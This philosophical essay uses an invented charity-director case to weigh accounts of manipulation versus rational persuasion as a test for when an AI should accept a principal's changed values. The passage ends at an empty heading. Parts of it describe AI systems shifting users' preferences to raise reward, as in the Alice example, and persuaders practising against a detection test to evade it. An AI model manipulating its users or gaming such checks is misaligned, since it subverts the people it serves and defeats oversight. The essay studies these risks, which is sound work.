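# Manipulation and rational persuasion as a test of legitimate value change

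## The question an AI faces when its principal's values change

Manipulation and rational persuasion are two ways of changing another person's mind. Rational persuasion gives the other person evidence and reasons to weigh. Manipulation works differently, and philosophers disagree about how. They have mostly debated whether one person, such as an advertiser, a doctor or a friend, treated another badly. The distinction could also help AI systems that act on a person's behalf for months at a time. If the person comes to want something different, the AI has to decide whether to follow the new wish or hold back, and it could consider, among other things, how the change came about.

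### The foundation case

In an invented case, the director of a charitable foundation has told an AI to spend the year's budget on shelter for homeless people. The AI finds providers, compares bids and pays invoices. The director already knows that many farms keep animals in bad conditions, which she finds regrettable but gives little weight. Over the next six weeks she is in regular contact with some outside influence. Then she writes to the AI that farm animals matter more than the people she had planned to house, and orders it to move the money to animal charities. The case has six versions, which differ only in what happens during the six weeks, and her message is word for word the same in each.

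- (A) An advocate for farm animals gives her evidence about animal minds and arguments about what follows from it. He includes the studies that count against him, answers her objections, and points her to two philosophers who think he is wrong.
- (B) The advocate tells her only true things. He has tried out many facts on earlier donors and uses the ones that worked. He keeps quiet about true facts that would have slowed her down, such as how well the shelter programme was doing.
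- (C) The advocate has no new facts and hides nothing. Every evening he tells her that a decent person would be ashamed of her budget, and he makes it plain that he will go on until she gives in. By the sixth week she believes what she is saying.
- (D) The advocate shows her studies of animal suffering that he made up.
- (E) Nobody argues with her. She visits a farm a few times, stands in a shed full of hens, and comes home seeing animals differently.
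- (F) There is no advocate. A video app ranks clips by how long she is likely to watch. Clips of farm animals held her attention, so the app showed her more of them. Nobody at the company wanted her to care about animals, or knew that she had begun to.

The AI receives the same instruction in versions A and D. Obeying it in version D would give a forger control of the foundation's money through its director, while refusing it in version A would hold the director to an opinion she gave up after thinking it through.

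### What the words mean

The director is the AI's principal, meaning the person or group whose instructions and values the AI is there to serve. She has undergone a value change, which is a change in what someone cares about for its own sake. Many changes in instructions don't involve a value change. If she had moved the money from hostels to rent subsidies because subsidies keep more people housed, she would have changed her mind about means, and the AI could simply check whether she was right. In practice, the two kinds of change are hard to tell apart. Someone could say of version A that the director cared about suffering all along and has only corrected her estimate of where it is. The case stipulates that her values changed, but a real AI would have to find out whether they had.

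Coercion is influence by force or threat. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver, whose definition appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), describe it as creating incentives so strong that it would be unreasonable to expect any rational person to resist them. None of the six versions involves coercion. Rational persuasion offers evidence and reasons that the target can assess, and version A is as pure an example as a short story allows.

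Some influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion is manipulation. The encyclopedia's entry describes a hypothetical case in which Irving has failed to persuade Tonya by giving her reasons, and lists ten things he might try next. For example, he can make her feel guilty, nag her, exaggerate the advantages of his option, threaten to sulk, or make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. People commonly call all of these manipulation, though they have little in common on the surface. Other influence in this category may not be manipulation. Version E involves neither coercion nor an exchange of reasons, but few people would say that a shed full of hens manipulated anybody. As a starting point, manipulation is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that people usually think objectionable. Rival accounts differ over what makes it objectionable.

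The word "objectionable" matters because to say that Irving manipulated Tonya is normally to criticise Irving. "Manipulate" can be neutral, as when a pilot manipulates the controls, and a few writers use it neutrally of people too. The philosopher Allen Wood argued against making blame part of the definition. He thought a word like "manipulation" is most useful when it describes facts about what someone did, which can then be grounds for condemning it. An AI has a more immediate reason to agree with him. If "manipulation" just meant "wrongful influence", the AI would need to know that the advocate acted wrongly before it could apply the word, so it would learn nothing by applying it.

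A charge of manipulation is a complaint against the advocate, but the AI has to decide what to do about the director. Even for the advocate, the charge does not always settle whether the manipulation was wrong. The encyclopedia's example is an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where the bomb is, which most people would think justified.

### Why the question arises for AI

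An AI that aims to satisfy people can succeed by changing what satisfies them. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), a call for research across several disciplines, describes aligning AI with human preferences as futile unless AI's builders admit that AI can alter those preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives an example in which Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant was rewarded in training for her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health produces more satisfaction than pestering her about vegetables. Alice ends up eating badly without guilt, and she endorses the influence that led her to do so.

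An AI can't settle the question by asking Alice whether she is happy with the change, because her approval is part of what changed. The foundation's director would likewise approve of her new values in all six versions. Using her old values is no more neutral, because judged by those values, the change looks like a mistake however it happened. A third option is to serve the preferences a person would have if she knew more. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that this avoids the hard problem of what to do when even a person's informed preferences change.

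Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, argued in 2018 that the danger would exist even without a crude training target like the one in Alice's story. Machine-learning systems often go wrong on inputs unlike their training data, and researchers can construct adversarial examples, which are inputs that reliably make them fail. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be more robust. People's moral reactions may make sense only within a fairly small range of situations, and a well-meaning AI could push its users outside that range. It could give them new powers faster than their moral thinking could adjust. Its sincere attempts to find out what someone likes most could amount to a search for whatever makes that person's judgement fail. A user could also ask it for moral arguments and get ones that are extremely persuasive but wrong.

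One researcher replied that people have a defence against this, because they can use explicit reasoning to notice when a gut reaction has gone wrong. Dai granted that intuition and reasoning check each other. But both can err in the same direction, and he doubted that the check would hold against a persuader much stronger than any human. He suggested that cults and Nazism may already be cases of human persuaders getting past it.

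His other worry was deliberate attack. When many AIs serve many owners, each owner stands to gain by using an AI to shift other people's values. Dai noticed that the attacker has a much easier job than the defender, because an attacker can measure success by checking whether the target has adopted the value or started spending money as the attacker wants. A defender has to tell manipulation from useful information, and nobody has a clear rule for that. Cutting the director off from all outside contact would protect her from the forger in version D, but it would also prevent the conversation in version A.

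A reader challenged the idea of corrupted values by asking Dai how a person's values can be wrong if they are themselves the standard. Dai had no definite answer, but he said that some values seem less arbitrary than others. Values with deep philosophical justifications are at one end of the range, and a value that someone acquired because a cosmic ray hit his brain would be at the other. This intuition is hard to turn into instructions for a machine.

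Nora Ammann, a researcher on AI and philosophy, framed the problem in a way that does not require answering this objection. Her 2023 workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, rests on three claims: human values are malleable, some changes in them are legitimate and others are not, and AI systems increasingly affect how people's values change. She concludes that AI must neither cause illegitimate value change nor prevent legitimate value change. A value change is legitimate in this sense if it came about in an acceptable way, whatever the merit of the resulting value.

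Ammann's examples involve coming to love jazz, which hardly anyone thinks is wrong. Daniel finds jazz boring but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts, and slowly comes to love it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and psychoactive drugs to make its members love it too. Finley has no view of jazz until a recommender system starts showing videos about its joys, and a few weeks later Finley is obsessed. Most people would call Daniel's change fine and Elsa's objectionable, and the value itself can't explain the difference because all three end up with the same one. Ammann attributes the difference to how far each person determined the process and could have changed course. She leaves Finley's case unresolved because it has elements of both. Version F of the foundation case resembles Finley's, but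 also involves a budget.

Ammann's second requirement, that AI must not block legitimate change, is easy to neglect because having the AI stick to the principal's original values might seem safe. She gives two reasons against doing so. The first, which she takes from John Stuart Mill, is that people have often been wrong about what is valuable, so they need room to revise their views. The second, which she borrows from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, is that explicit statements of a value narrow attention to whatever the statement captures, as grade averages do in schools. People are less likely to notice what an instruction like "fund shelter for homeless people" leaves out as the AI gets better at pursuing it.

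A critic of Ammann's argument denied that values in the strict sense should change at all. On this view, a person's basic values are exactly the ones she does not want altered, and what looks like value change is a revision of lesser preferences that serve them. The critic conceded that actual people are too confused about their values to sort them this way. Even if they could sort them perfectly, they would still need to tell legitimate revisions of the lesser preferences from manipulated ones. Suppose the director's basic value was always to relieve suffering. She would still have had to conclude that it requires helping animals first, and in version D a forgery would have led her to that conclusion.

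### Limiting one's own influence and judging someone else's

An AI needs different abilities to meet Ammann's two requirements. It has to limit its own influence to avoid causing illegitimate change, but to avoid blocking legitimate change, it has to judge changes that other people or systems have already caused.

A proposal in *Constructive Alignment* (2026) shows the difference. The paper's own example is a recommender system that optimises for immediate enjoyment, serves ever faster clips, and shortens its users' attention spans as a by-product. The paper proposes capping how far and how fast a system may shift a person's preferences. The designer compares how those preferences would develop under the system's policy π (its way of choosing what to do) and under a baseline policy π₀, which in some settings would mean intervening as little as possible. If the preferences take the form of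 probability distributions, the designer can calculate the distance between them using a standard measure such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and apply the cap to that distance.

An AI can at least attempt this for its own conduct, because it can choose a milder policy. The same measure is useless for judging the director's six weeks, since her values moved the same distance in every version. A cap on distance would flag the honest argument in version A as readily as the forgery in version D, and it would allow a small shift produced by lies.

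Philosophers' accounts of manipulation look more promising, since they concern how an influence works. But philosophers developed most of them to judge the influencer's act, and many therefore make manipulation depend on what the influencer intended. Marcia Baron's requirement is weaker. She thinks someone can manipulate without realising it, by wanting to get his way and being reckless about the means. Either way, the answer depends on the advocate's state of mind, which the director's AI cannot observe. In version F an app takes the advocate's place, so there is no such state of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several options for influences of that kind. One can drop the requirement of intent, or keep it and say that the app doesn't manipulate anyone, or does so only in a looser sense. One can also locate the fault in a lack of care about how the influence works,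 whether in the system or in its designers. Anyone deciding whether to blame the company needs to choose between these options, but it is much less obvious that the director's AI does. The AI has to decide whether her new value deserves the deference that her old one had, and it would be strange if that depended entirely on whether somebody intended the change.

An AI worried about its own influence on its principal's values can usually say less. It has no similarly cautious option when judging someone else's influence, because declining to act on the principal's new value leaves the old one in force.

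### Four demands on a usable test

A test for judging someone else's influence should first sort the clear cases correctly. Daniel's change and version A should pass, and Elsa's change and version D should fail. A debatable verdict on the farm visit or the video feed counts little against a test, since thoughtful people disagree about those cases anyway. But a test isn't worth refining if the forged studies pass it or the open argument fails it.

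The test should also be content-neutral: it should judge how someone acquired a value without first judging whether the value is right. An AI that already knew how much hens matter could ignore how the value was acquired and act on that knowledge, but it would then be running the foundation by its own values. Neutrality is hard to maintain because, according to the encyclopedia's entry, making Tonya feel guilty may not be manipulation at all if what she plans to do is seriously immoral. The verdict on the nightly guilt trips in version C could therefore depend on whether neglecting farm animals *is* seriously immoral, which is the question in dispute. One rough check is to swap the causes. If an advocate for the homeless used the same methods on the director of an animal charity, the verdict should be the same. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) includes this symmetry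 in its example of a distorted value judgement, in which someone who cares about a forest is unconsciously pressured by an AI into putting economic needs above it, "or vice versa".

The test must also rely on facts that an AI could obtain. Such facts are scarce, as the same study illustrates. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, looking for signs that it had distorted users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. They found signs of actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, of actions in 0.018%, and of value judgements in none. They warn that the last result may not be good news, because a transcript seldom shows a person's authentic values, which leaves little to compare a new judgement with. The researchers had the whole of each conversation, while the foundation's AI might have only the director's email and calendar.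 With those it could look up the studies in version D and discover that nobody ran them. It would struggle to learn what the advocate in version B chose to leave out, and it might never hear of the evening calls in version C.

Finally, the test should work even against a persuader who knows what it is. If the AI looks for false statements, a competent forger will stop forging and act like the advocate in version B. Dai's point about measurement applies here, since an attacking AI could practise against a copy of the test until it passed. It could do the same with the automated filter that Dai once sketched, which would flag messages that an uncompromised person would be unlikely to write. Someone could also use a known test to make a legitimate change of values look like the result of manipulation. After an honest conversation like the one in version A, a shelter provider about to lose its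 funding could plant a few forged studies in the director's inbox so that the AI concludes someone deceived her.

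## Influence that bypasses reason or stays hidden

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, says that if any view of manipulation dominates the literature, it is that a manipulator must bypass or subvert the target's rational capacities, though he thinks this is false. The view would suit the director's AI because it concerns her reasoning, not the advocate's motives or the importance of hens. But "bypass" has at least three meanings, and they lead to different verdicts.

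### Three senses of bypassing reason

In the strictest sense, an influence bypasses reason if it changes what someone does or wants without any input from their rational deliberation. The stock example is an imaginary subliminal advertisement that makes people buy a cola they never thought about buying. Real subliminal advertising almost certainly doesn't work that way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Gorin borrows an example about values from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Beth is an academic whose dean wishes she worked harder. The dean hires psychologists who brainwash her, giving her the attitudes of a driven scholar and removing the values that had held her back, without letting her think about whether to become that kind of person.

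The philosopher Eric Cave defines "motive manipulation" as influence that works through motives a person is not conscious of. Suppose the director had long forgotten her childhood attachment to a pet hen. If the advocate's photographs influenced her by stirring that attachment, that would be motive manipulation. Cave doesn't claim that all manipulation works through unconscious motives.

An AI that discovered any of these influences would have good reason to distrust the resulting value. But very little of what people call manipulation works this way. None of Irving's ten tactics does, since Tonya thinks about what to do in every case. Gorin's counterexample is a presidential candidate, Jones, who quotes Scripture to religious conservatives although he is very sceptical about God. His plan works only if the voters reason about what they hear and conclude that he is like them, and that this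 is a reason to vote for him.

Gorin then considers the weaker claim that manipulators subvert people's rational capacities. He defines these as the capacities to revise one's beliefs logically, weigh options against one's beliefs, values and preferences, adjust all of those in light of new information, and act on the result. Some manipulators put their targets in a state that disables these capacities, such as officials who frighten the public before they introduce a security bill. Others leave the target's state of mind unchanged and exploit a flaw already in the target's reasoning. In one of Gorin's cases, a ninety-year-old patient with at most six months to live demands an expensive treatment that her doctor thinks is futile. He tells her, truthfully, that 10% of patients don't survive it, though he could equally have said that 90% do. She decides that the treatment is too risky.

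One could account for the doctor's framing trick by saying that an influence subverts reason whenever it stops a person's rational capacities from helping her achieve her ends. Gorin finds exceptions even to this definition. For example, a doctor could use the same trick to help a severely depressed patient reach the decision that fits her own considered judgement.

In the medical cases, the patient's ends stay fixed, so one can ask whether her decision served them. When the ends themselves change, as the director's did, neither the old ones nor the new ones are a neutral standard for judging the change. One could instead say that reasoning well means responding to whatever reasons there really are. But then the AI would have to know whether there really is more reason to help hens than homeless people, and the test would no longer be content-neutral.

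On a less demanding definition, influence only has to bypass *conscious* reasoning to be manipulative. The doctor's choice of words qualifies if his patient doesn't notice its effect on her. So does much of the influence that psychologists attribute to fast, automatic processes people can't observe in themselves. The simplest way to bypass someone's conscious reasoning is to escape her attention altogether, and several philosophers have based a separate account of manipulation, as hidden influence, on this idea.

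In the loosest sense, an influence bypasses reason if it introduces something non-rational into the target's deliberation. She still deliberates, and may notice everything that is happening, but something other than evidence and argument affects the result. This sense follows one reading of a remark by the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone but perverts the way she reaches decisions, forms preferences or adopts goals.

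This definition covers guilt trips, but it also covers a lot of influence that hardly anyone objects to. A gruesome picture on a cigarette packet may tell smokers nothing new. Dressing up for a job interview gives the interviewer very little evidence of what the candidate is usually like. The philosopher Anne Barnhill, in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, makes a similar complaint about Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp's account of psychological manipulation, which covers any influence that works through mental processes other than those involved in understanding. That account would make it manipulative to ask somebody out flirtatiously.

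So the account has a problem with either sense of "bypass". In the strict sense, it doesn't count guilt trips, nagging or flattery as manipulation. In Barnhill's fictional example of flattery, Dick Cheney gets George W. Bush to approve an invasion by telling him that he is the kind of man who makes tough decisions. Bush thinks about the invasion before he approves it, so Cheney hasn't bypassed his deliberation. In the loose sense, the account does count Cheney's flattery as manipulation, but it also counts the cigarette packet and the smart suit.

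An obvious solution is to count fitting emotions as part of reason. Fear is a sensible response to lung cancer, and Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, note that many philosophers regard a negative emotion towards an injustice as a rational response to it. This makes the account more believable about people, but much harder to apply. Barnhill describes two weekends on which Janice's father makes her feel guilty until she gives in. In the first case, he wants her to cancel a holiday in Brazil because he thinks she should save her money. In the second, she has embezzled money from her employer and he wants her to return it. Barnhill counts only the first as manipulation. The father uses guilt just as persistently in both cases, and the obvious difference is that Janice has done something wrong in the second.

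Version C has the same problem, since the verdict would depend on whether the director ought to have felt ashamed of her budget. Barnhill's other pair of cases is less contentious and supports the same conclusion. A seller bakes cookies before showing a house so that the smell will attract offers, and a bakery puts cookies in an open window to attract customers. Barnhill considers only the seller manipulative. The smell affects people in the same way in both cases, but it is a reason to buy a cookie and not much of a reason to buy a house.

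### Nudges that give reasons

Some apparently non-rational influences may be more rational than they look. The debate about nudges is the best test of this. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who introduced the term, define a nudge as any aspect of how options are presented that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding anything or significantly affecting economic incentives. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* (2025) gives three examples: treating people as organ donors unless they opt out, reminding them to see a dentist, and putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria. Putting the food at eye level doesn't give people information about health or force them to eat it.

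Defenders of nudges often say that nudges are unavoidable, since a cafeteria has to put some food at eye level. The encyclopedia's entry gives the counterexample of a man on a crowded subway train. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job off the train just as the doors close.

Neil Levy offers a bolder defence of nudges, arguing that they don't bypass reasoning. In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019), he calls a psychological mechanism a reasoning mechanism if its proper function is to respond appropriately to reasons, whether or not the person is conscious of it. He argues that defaults and frames work as implicit recommendations. People take a default as a sign that whoever designed the form thinks it is a good choice, and it is often rational to follow a recommendation.

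One of Levy's examples is an experiment with lung specialists. In the control group, 54% said they would order a CT scan for a certain patient. The researchers told another group that a scan had already been ordered but not yet carried out, and 71% let it go ahead. The researchers saw this as bias because they thought only clinical information should matter. Levy disagrees, because another doctor's decision to order a scan is evidence that the patient needs one.

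Ballot order is a harder case for Levy. Candidates at the top get a small advantage, although their position usually has nothing to do with their quality. Levy suggests that voters treat the order as a recommendation. They are mistaken, but he thinks the mechanism that misleads them is still one for responding to reasons. He allows that priming might be an exception. He also accepts that a badly designed nudge can undermine someone's autonomy, but in his view it does so by giving them bad reasons, as a lie does.

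Levy makes a good case that automatic responses needn't be irrational, but his account gives the AI little guidance. If a mechanism counts as reasoning even when it misfires on a ballot paper, then almost any influence engages reasoning, including forged studies, and the test depends entirely on telling good reasons from bad ones. Frames also probably don't work only as recommendations. Gorin's doctor could have openly recommended against the treatment, but he quoted the mortality figure to avoid voicing that opinion, and the figure swayed a patient who was adamant that no treatment is futile.

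Levy had earlier defended a narrower class of nudges in *Nudges in a post-truth world* (2017). These "nudges to reason" change people's minds by making them more responsive to genuine evidence, for example by choosing a source they won't dismiss. In version A, the advocate might ask a cattle farmer to hand over the studies because the director distrusts activists. A critic can object that a study is equally good evidence whoever delivers it, so the farmer must be influencing something other than the director's reason. Geoff Keeling argued that such nudges fail to respect autonomy. Levy (2017), in *Nudges to reason*, replied that Keeling had shown at most that these nudges may threaten autonomy when used in certain ways. Levy seems right. If the farmer gets the director to read a sound study that she would otherwise have thrown away, the AI has no reason to trust her new value less.

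Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, agrees that a nudged person can reason well. Many of the rules of thumb that nudges rely on are good ones, and people can drop them when they see a better way to reason. But this raises a different worry, that a designer can count on people to guide themselves competently towards the designer's ends. Gorin goes further, arguing that someone can manipulate others using only sound arguments. If either is right, the AI can't conclude that an influence was legitimate just because the director reasoned well under it.

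### Hidden influence

Perhaps manipulation depends on whether the target notices the influence. The political theorist Alan Ware wrote in 1981 that manipulation is covert, meaning that the target doesn't know or understand how someone is influencing her. Alan Strudler thinks an influence is manipulative if it works *only because* the target is unaware of the chain of events behind it, though he doesn't consider this a full account of manipulation. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the best-known version, which defines manipulation as hidden influence. An influence is hidden if the target isn't consciously aware of it and couldn't easily become so.

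These conditions can lead to different conclusions about the same case. Few people understand how a good lecturer holds their attention, so on a strict reading of Ware, a good lecture is manipulative. Under Strudler's condition, it wouldn't be if the lecture would work just as well on an audience that had studied rhetoric. Susser and colleagues' condition also depends on how hard it would have been for the audience to find out how the lecturer held their attention.

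On the hidden-influence view, whether influence is manipulative depends on whether the person is aware of it, not on whether she responds rationally. Defenders illustrate this with someone who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. Some friends tempt her with the finest martinis, and she gives in. She decided badly, but the view holds that they didn't manipulate her, because she knew what they were doing. Other friends, who know that she worries about her weight, share articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them. She decides not to drink, unaware of what they are doing. On this view, these friends did manipulate her, even though she agrees that she shouldn't drink.

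That verdict on the articles may be a fair complaint about the friends, but it is a poor guide for the director's AI. If someone had quietly left good books about animal minds on the director's desk, the AI might wonder why he was so quiet about it. But that wouldn't mean she had learned anything false from the books, or that her new value deserved less weight.

Sunstein objects that "hidden" is too hard to define. A warning on a cigarette packet is in plain view, but the government doesn't explain the psychology that makes it effective. Defenders of the view answer that people don't need to know the psychology, because they can rely on sensible assumptions about why the warning is there. If the alcohol industry had paid officials to introduce the warnings so that smokers would take up drinking, those assumptions would be false and the influence would be hidden. On this reading, an influence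 is hidden when it escapes notice by undermining assumptions that people can usually rely on.

This answers Sunstein fairly well, but a lot of manipulation happens openly. Barnhill points out that Janice may be clearly aware that her father is manipulating her, and how, and still feel guilty and cancel the trip. Nagging would hardly work if nobody noticed it. Jongepier and Klenk add online examples, such as Netflix starting the next episode automatically, or advertisements for camping gear that appear just after someone has watched a documentary about the outdoors. People complain that such advertisements are obviously manipulative, which would be a misuse of the word if manipulation had to be hidden.

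Defenders of the hidden-influence view can deny that Janice's father manipulated her. They say that he coerced her if she couldn't resist him, and that she simply acted on a bad reason if she could. This reply saves the definition but doesn't help the AI. In version C, the AI would conclude that the advocate didn't manipulate the director, but it would still have to decide how to judge a value she acquired by being shamed every evening for six weeks.

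Jongepier and Klenk describe other ways to defend the view. One is to require only that the influencer *tries* to hide what he is doing, which means a company can manipulate even users who see through it. Another is to distinguish two kinds of awareness. Someone enthralled by a first date may know in a detached way that the other person is putting on a show and still be taken in by it. The director in version C could be in this position if she joked to a colleague about the nightly sermons in week two, but by week five was using the advocate's phrases without noticing where she got them. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, had already dropped the hiddenness requirement, arguing that manipulation is sometimes hidden but always careless.

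### Hidden intentions

Someone may influence others openly and still hide what he wants. Radim Belohrad claims manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. Othello hears every word Iago says to him but thinks Iago is his friend. Jones's voters know he wants their votes, but they don't know he doubts the Scripture he quotes. People who misread someone's aims are less likely to ask whether they should resist him.

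The same open cases are a problem here. A teenager who nags for a new phone isn't hiding what he wants, and neither are adolescents who press a friend to smoke. Gregory Whitfield's definition requires less. On his definition, a manipulator intentionally tries to make someone want or do something other than what he thinks she wants, using methods that obscure his intentions and make them deniable. Janice's father might fit this definition, since he can always say that he was only worried about her safety, but the teenager still doesn't. According to the encyclopedia's entry, nagging and peer pressure probably don't have to be plausibly deniable to work or to count as manipulation.

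People can also hide their intentions without manipulating anyone. A teacher may defend a position she rejects so that her students learn to answer it.

### Disclosure as a test

A practical check suggested by ideas about hidden influence is to imagine telling the target everything, and then ask whether the influence would still work, or whether the influencer would still be willing to use it. The two questions can have different answers. A salesman may conceal a trick that would have worked anyway, and a nag will carry on openly whether or not the nagging works.

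Anthropic's constitution, published in 2026, describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It treats it as a warning sign of manipulation if Claude is influencing someone in a way that it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, or that it expects the person to be upset to learn about. Calling this a warning sign rather than proof is about right, because people often leave harmless influence unmentioned, such as why they chose a particular suit for an interview, and a shameless person may willingly disclose something harmful. The check is also better suited to an AI's own conduct than to anyone else's. The director's AI could ask the advocate whether he would have been willing to disclose his methods, but a man who makes up studies would readily lie about that too.

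Researchers can test whether an influence still works when people know about it. George Loewenstein and colleagues, in *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), had people fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a record of the treatment someone would want if she became too ill to say, on a form with a default answer. The researchers told some people about the default before they chose, and told others afterwards and let them revise their choices. The default still influenced people's choices. Hendrik Bruns and colleagues, in *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (2018), used a default to raise contributions to reducing carbon emissions in a laboratory experiment. They told some participants that the default might influence them, told others what it was for, and told a third group both. None of these disclosures significantly changed the default's effect.

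In seven experiments reported in *Ethically Deployed Defaults* (2016), Mary Steffel, Elanor Williams and Ruth Pogacar found that disclosure changed how fair people thought a default was but didn't make it less influential. Their explanation is that defaults lead people to concentrate on reasons for choosing the default, and that people who know this still don't know how to correct for it. Getting people to say which option they preferred, as in a forced choice, did reduce the effect.

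The evidence on labelling AI-written text is mixed. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues had about 1,600 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some people that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages shifted people's views by nearly 10 percentage points on average. The labels did not significantly change this effect, even though more than nine in ten people who saw a label believed it.

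In *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated* (2024), Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi did find an effect, but on news headlines. In two experiments with nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain, labelling a headline as AI-generated lowered people's ratings of its accuracy and their willingness to share it, whether the headline was true or false and whether a human or an AI had written it. Labelling a headline as false had about three times the effect.

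If an influence had to meet Strudler's condition to be manipulative, most of the influences in these experiments wouldn't count, since they didn't depend on ignorance. But an influence might keep working after disclosure for two different reasons. Levy would expect defaults to keep working because they are recommendations, and pointing out a recommendation doesn't make it any less of one. If Steffel and colleagues are right, defaults keep working because a warning doesn't equip people to resist them. An AI can't tell which explanation applies just from seeing that disclosure made no difference. The experiments also measured only single choices, policy opinions and reactions to headlines, and none tracked what someone cares about over six weeks of contact with an advocate.

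People can also resist an influence without being aware of it. De Marco and Douglas (2023) discuss the cafeteria and the donor form, and argue that a nudge can be easy to resist even if it isn't transparent. A diner who wants cake can reach past the salad without knowing why the staff put it there.

A persuader who knows about the disclosure test can exploit this. In the first week, the advocate in version B could tell the director that he has picked the facts that work best on donors and left out the rest. He would have hidden much less, and the experiments on defaults suggest that his facts might work almost as well as they would without the disclosure.

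### What the AI would need to know about the director

The table applies these ideas to the six versions. It leaves out "no conscious deliberation" because in practice that is much the same as hidden influence.

| Version | No deliberation at all | Non-rational input | Hidden influence | Hidden intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: open argument | No | No | No | No |
| B: selected truths | No | No | Yes, unless she expected a one-sided case | Probably |
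| C: nightly shaming | No | Yes, unless the shame was fitting | No | No |
| D: forged studies | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| E: farm visits | No | Yes, unless her reaction was fitting | No | No |
| F: video feed | Perhaps | Probably | Yes, though nobody meant to hide it | No |

The bypassing accounts don't explain well what went wrong in version D. The director read the forged studies the advocate gave her, thought about them and drew a sensible conclusion, so the fault was in the studies and not in her reasoning. If a forged study counts as a non-rational input because it isn't really evidence, then the AI is checking whether her reasons were good, and the idea of bypassing adds nothing.

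The test of hidden influence does better, since version A passes it and version D fails, but the verdict on D depends on how the test is worded. The AI could quickly find out that nobody ran the studies, and presumably the director could have too. If she could easily have discovered the forgery, then it wasn't hidden under the simple form of Susser and colleagues' condition, which would make a clumsy forger less of a manipulator than a careful one. The version about usually reliable assumptions avoids this problem, because people can normally assume that a study they are shown exists, and a forger abuses that assumption however clumsy he is.

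Whether the influence in Version B was open depends on who the director thought she was dealing with. Most people expect an advocate to pick the facts that help his side, so if she knew he was one, she could have allowed for that. If he introduced himself as a neutral adviser, she had no reason to. She may also have known he was selecting facts without knowing he had tried them out on earlier donors. None of the definitions settles how much of this she needed to know for the influence to count as open.

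So the AI would need to know whether the director realised during those six weeks that someone was trying to change her priorities, what she thought he wanted, and what she took his methods to be. It would also have to judge what she could easily have found out, given her time, her expertise and anything that had made her suspicious. For Strudler's condition, it would also need to know whether the influence would have worked on her if she had known about it.

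The best evidence would be something she wrote at the time. If she wrote in an email in week three that "he only ever shows me the bad farms", that would show she had noticed the selection. Asking her now is less reliable, because people who have just learned about a trick may mistakenly believe they saw through it all along. If her emails don't mention the selection, that proves very little, because she might have noticed it and not thought it worth mentioning.

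People can be partly aware of an influence, as with the video feed in version F. The director surely knows that apps choose clips to keep people watching, but she may not know that this app had been showing her more and more farm animals, or that the clips contributed to her change of heart. Some defenders of the hidden-influence view say that manipulation requires someone to intend to hide the influence, which would mean the app didn't manipulate her. But she was no more able to scrutinize the clips' influence than if someone had planned it.

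In version E, by contrast, she noticed the hens affecting her as she stood among them at the farm, and nobody there was trying to win her over. The influence bypassed her reason only in the loosest sense, in that the visit gave her no argument for her new value. That is a weak ground for suspicion unless there is something wrong with coming to care about animals by going to see them.

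## Legitimate value change that does not come from argument

A strict test would accept a value change only if rational persuasion produced it, so the farm visits in version E would fail. Few philosophers would accept this test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation calls it a radical conclusion that no influence except rational persuasion is ever morally legitimate. Still, the designers of an AI might like the strict test because it is simple and sounds cautious.

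### What an argument for a value needs

Suppose the advocate in version A argues that hens suffer in sheds, that suffering matters whoever it happens to, and that the suffering of hens therefore matters. Studies can support the first premise. The director must already accept the second, or something else that implies it. The advocate could point out that the director would object to a man kicking a dog, and ask what makes a hen different. But that argument also starts from a judgement she already makes. Someone who cared about no animals could agree with every study and remain unmoved without making a logical mistake.

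Factual beliefs need premises too, but people can get new premises by looking. If the director doubts that the hens are injured, she can go and count the injured ones, but she can't learn by counting how much an injured hen matters compared with a man sleeping in a doorway.

In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) adapts a paradox from Galen Strawson to make a similar point. If a person's new value follows from her old ones, it isn't really new, since she has only worked out what she was already committed to. If it doesn't follow from them, the change seems to be something that happened to her rather than something she did. Callard also distinguishes deciding that one *ought* to value something from valuing it. A woman might conclude that her feminism commits her to a kind of political activism, yet remain as indifferent to that activism as before.

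Argument alone can't explain the director's change of values, even in version A. The advocate's arguments may have convinced her that her priorities were inconsistent, but she also came to care about hens, and something else must have helped with that, perhaps six weeks of thinking about them or the example of someone she had come to respect. People often acquire values by living with a dog, reading novels or doing a job for years. *Constructive Alignment* cites John Dewey's view that people's goals emerge while they act and change with the results. It also cites experiments in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preferences were weak. An AI that accepted only value changes produced purely by argument would have to reject version A, even though any usable test should pass it.

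### Transformative experience

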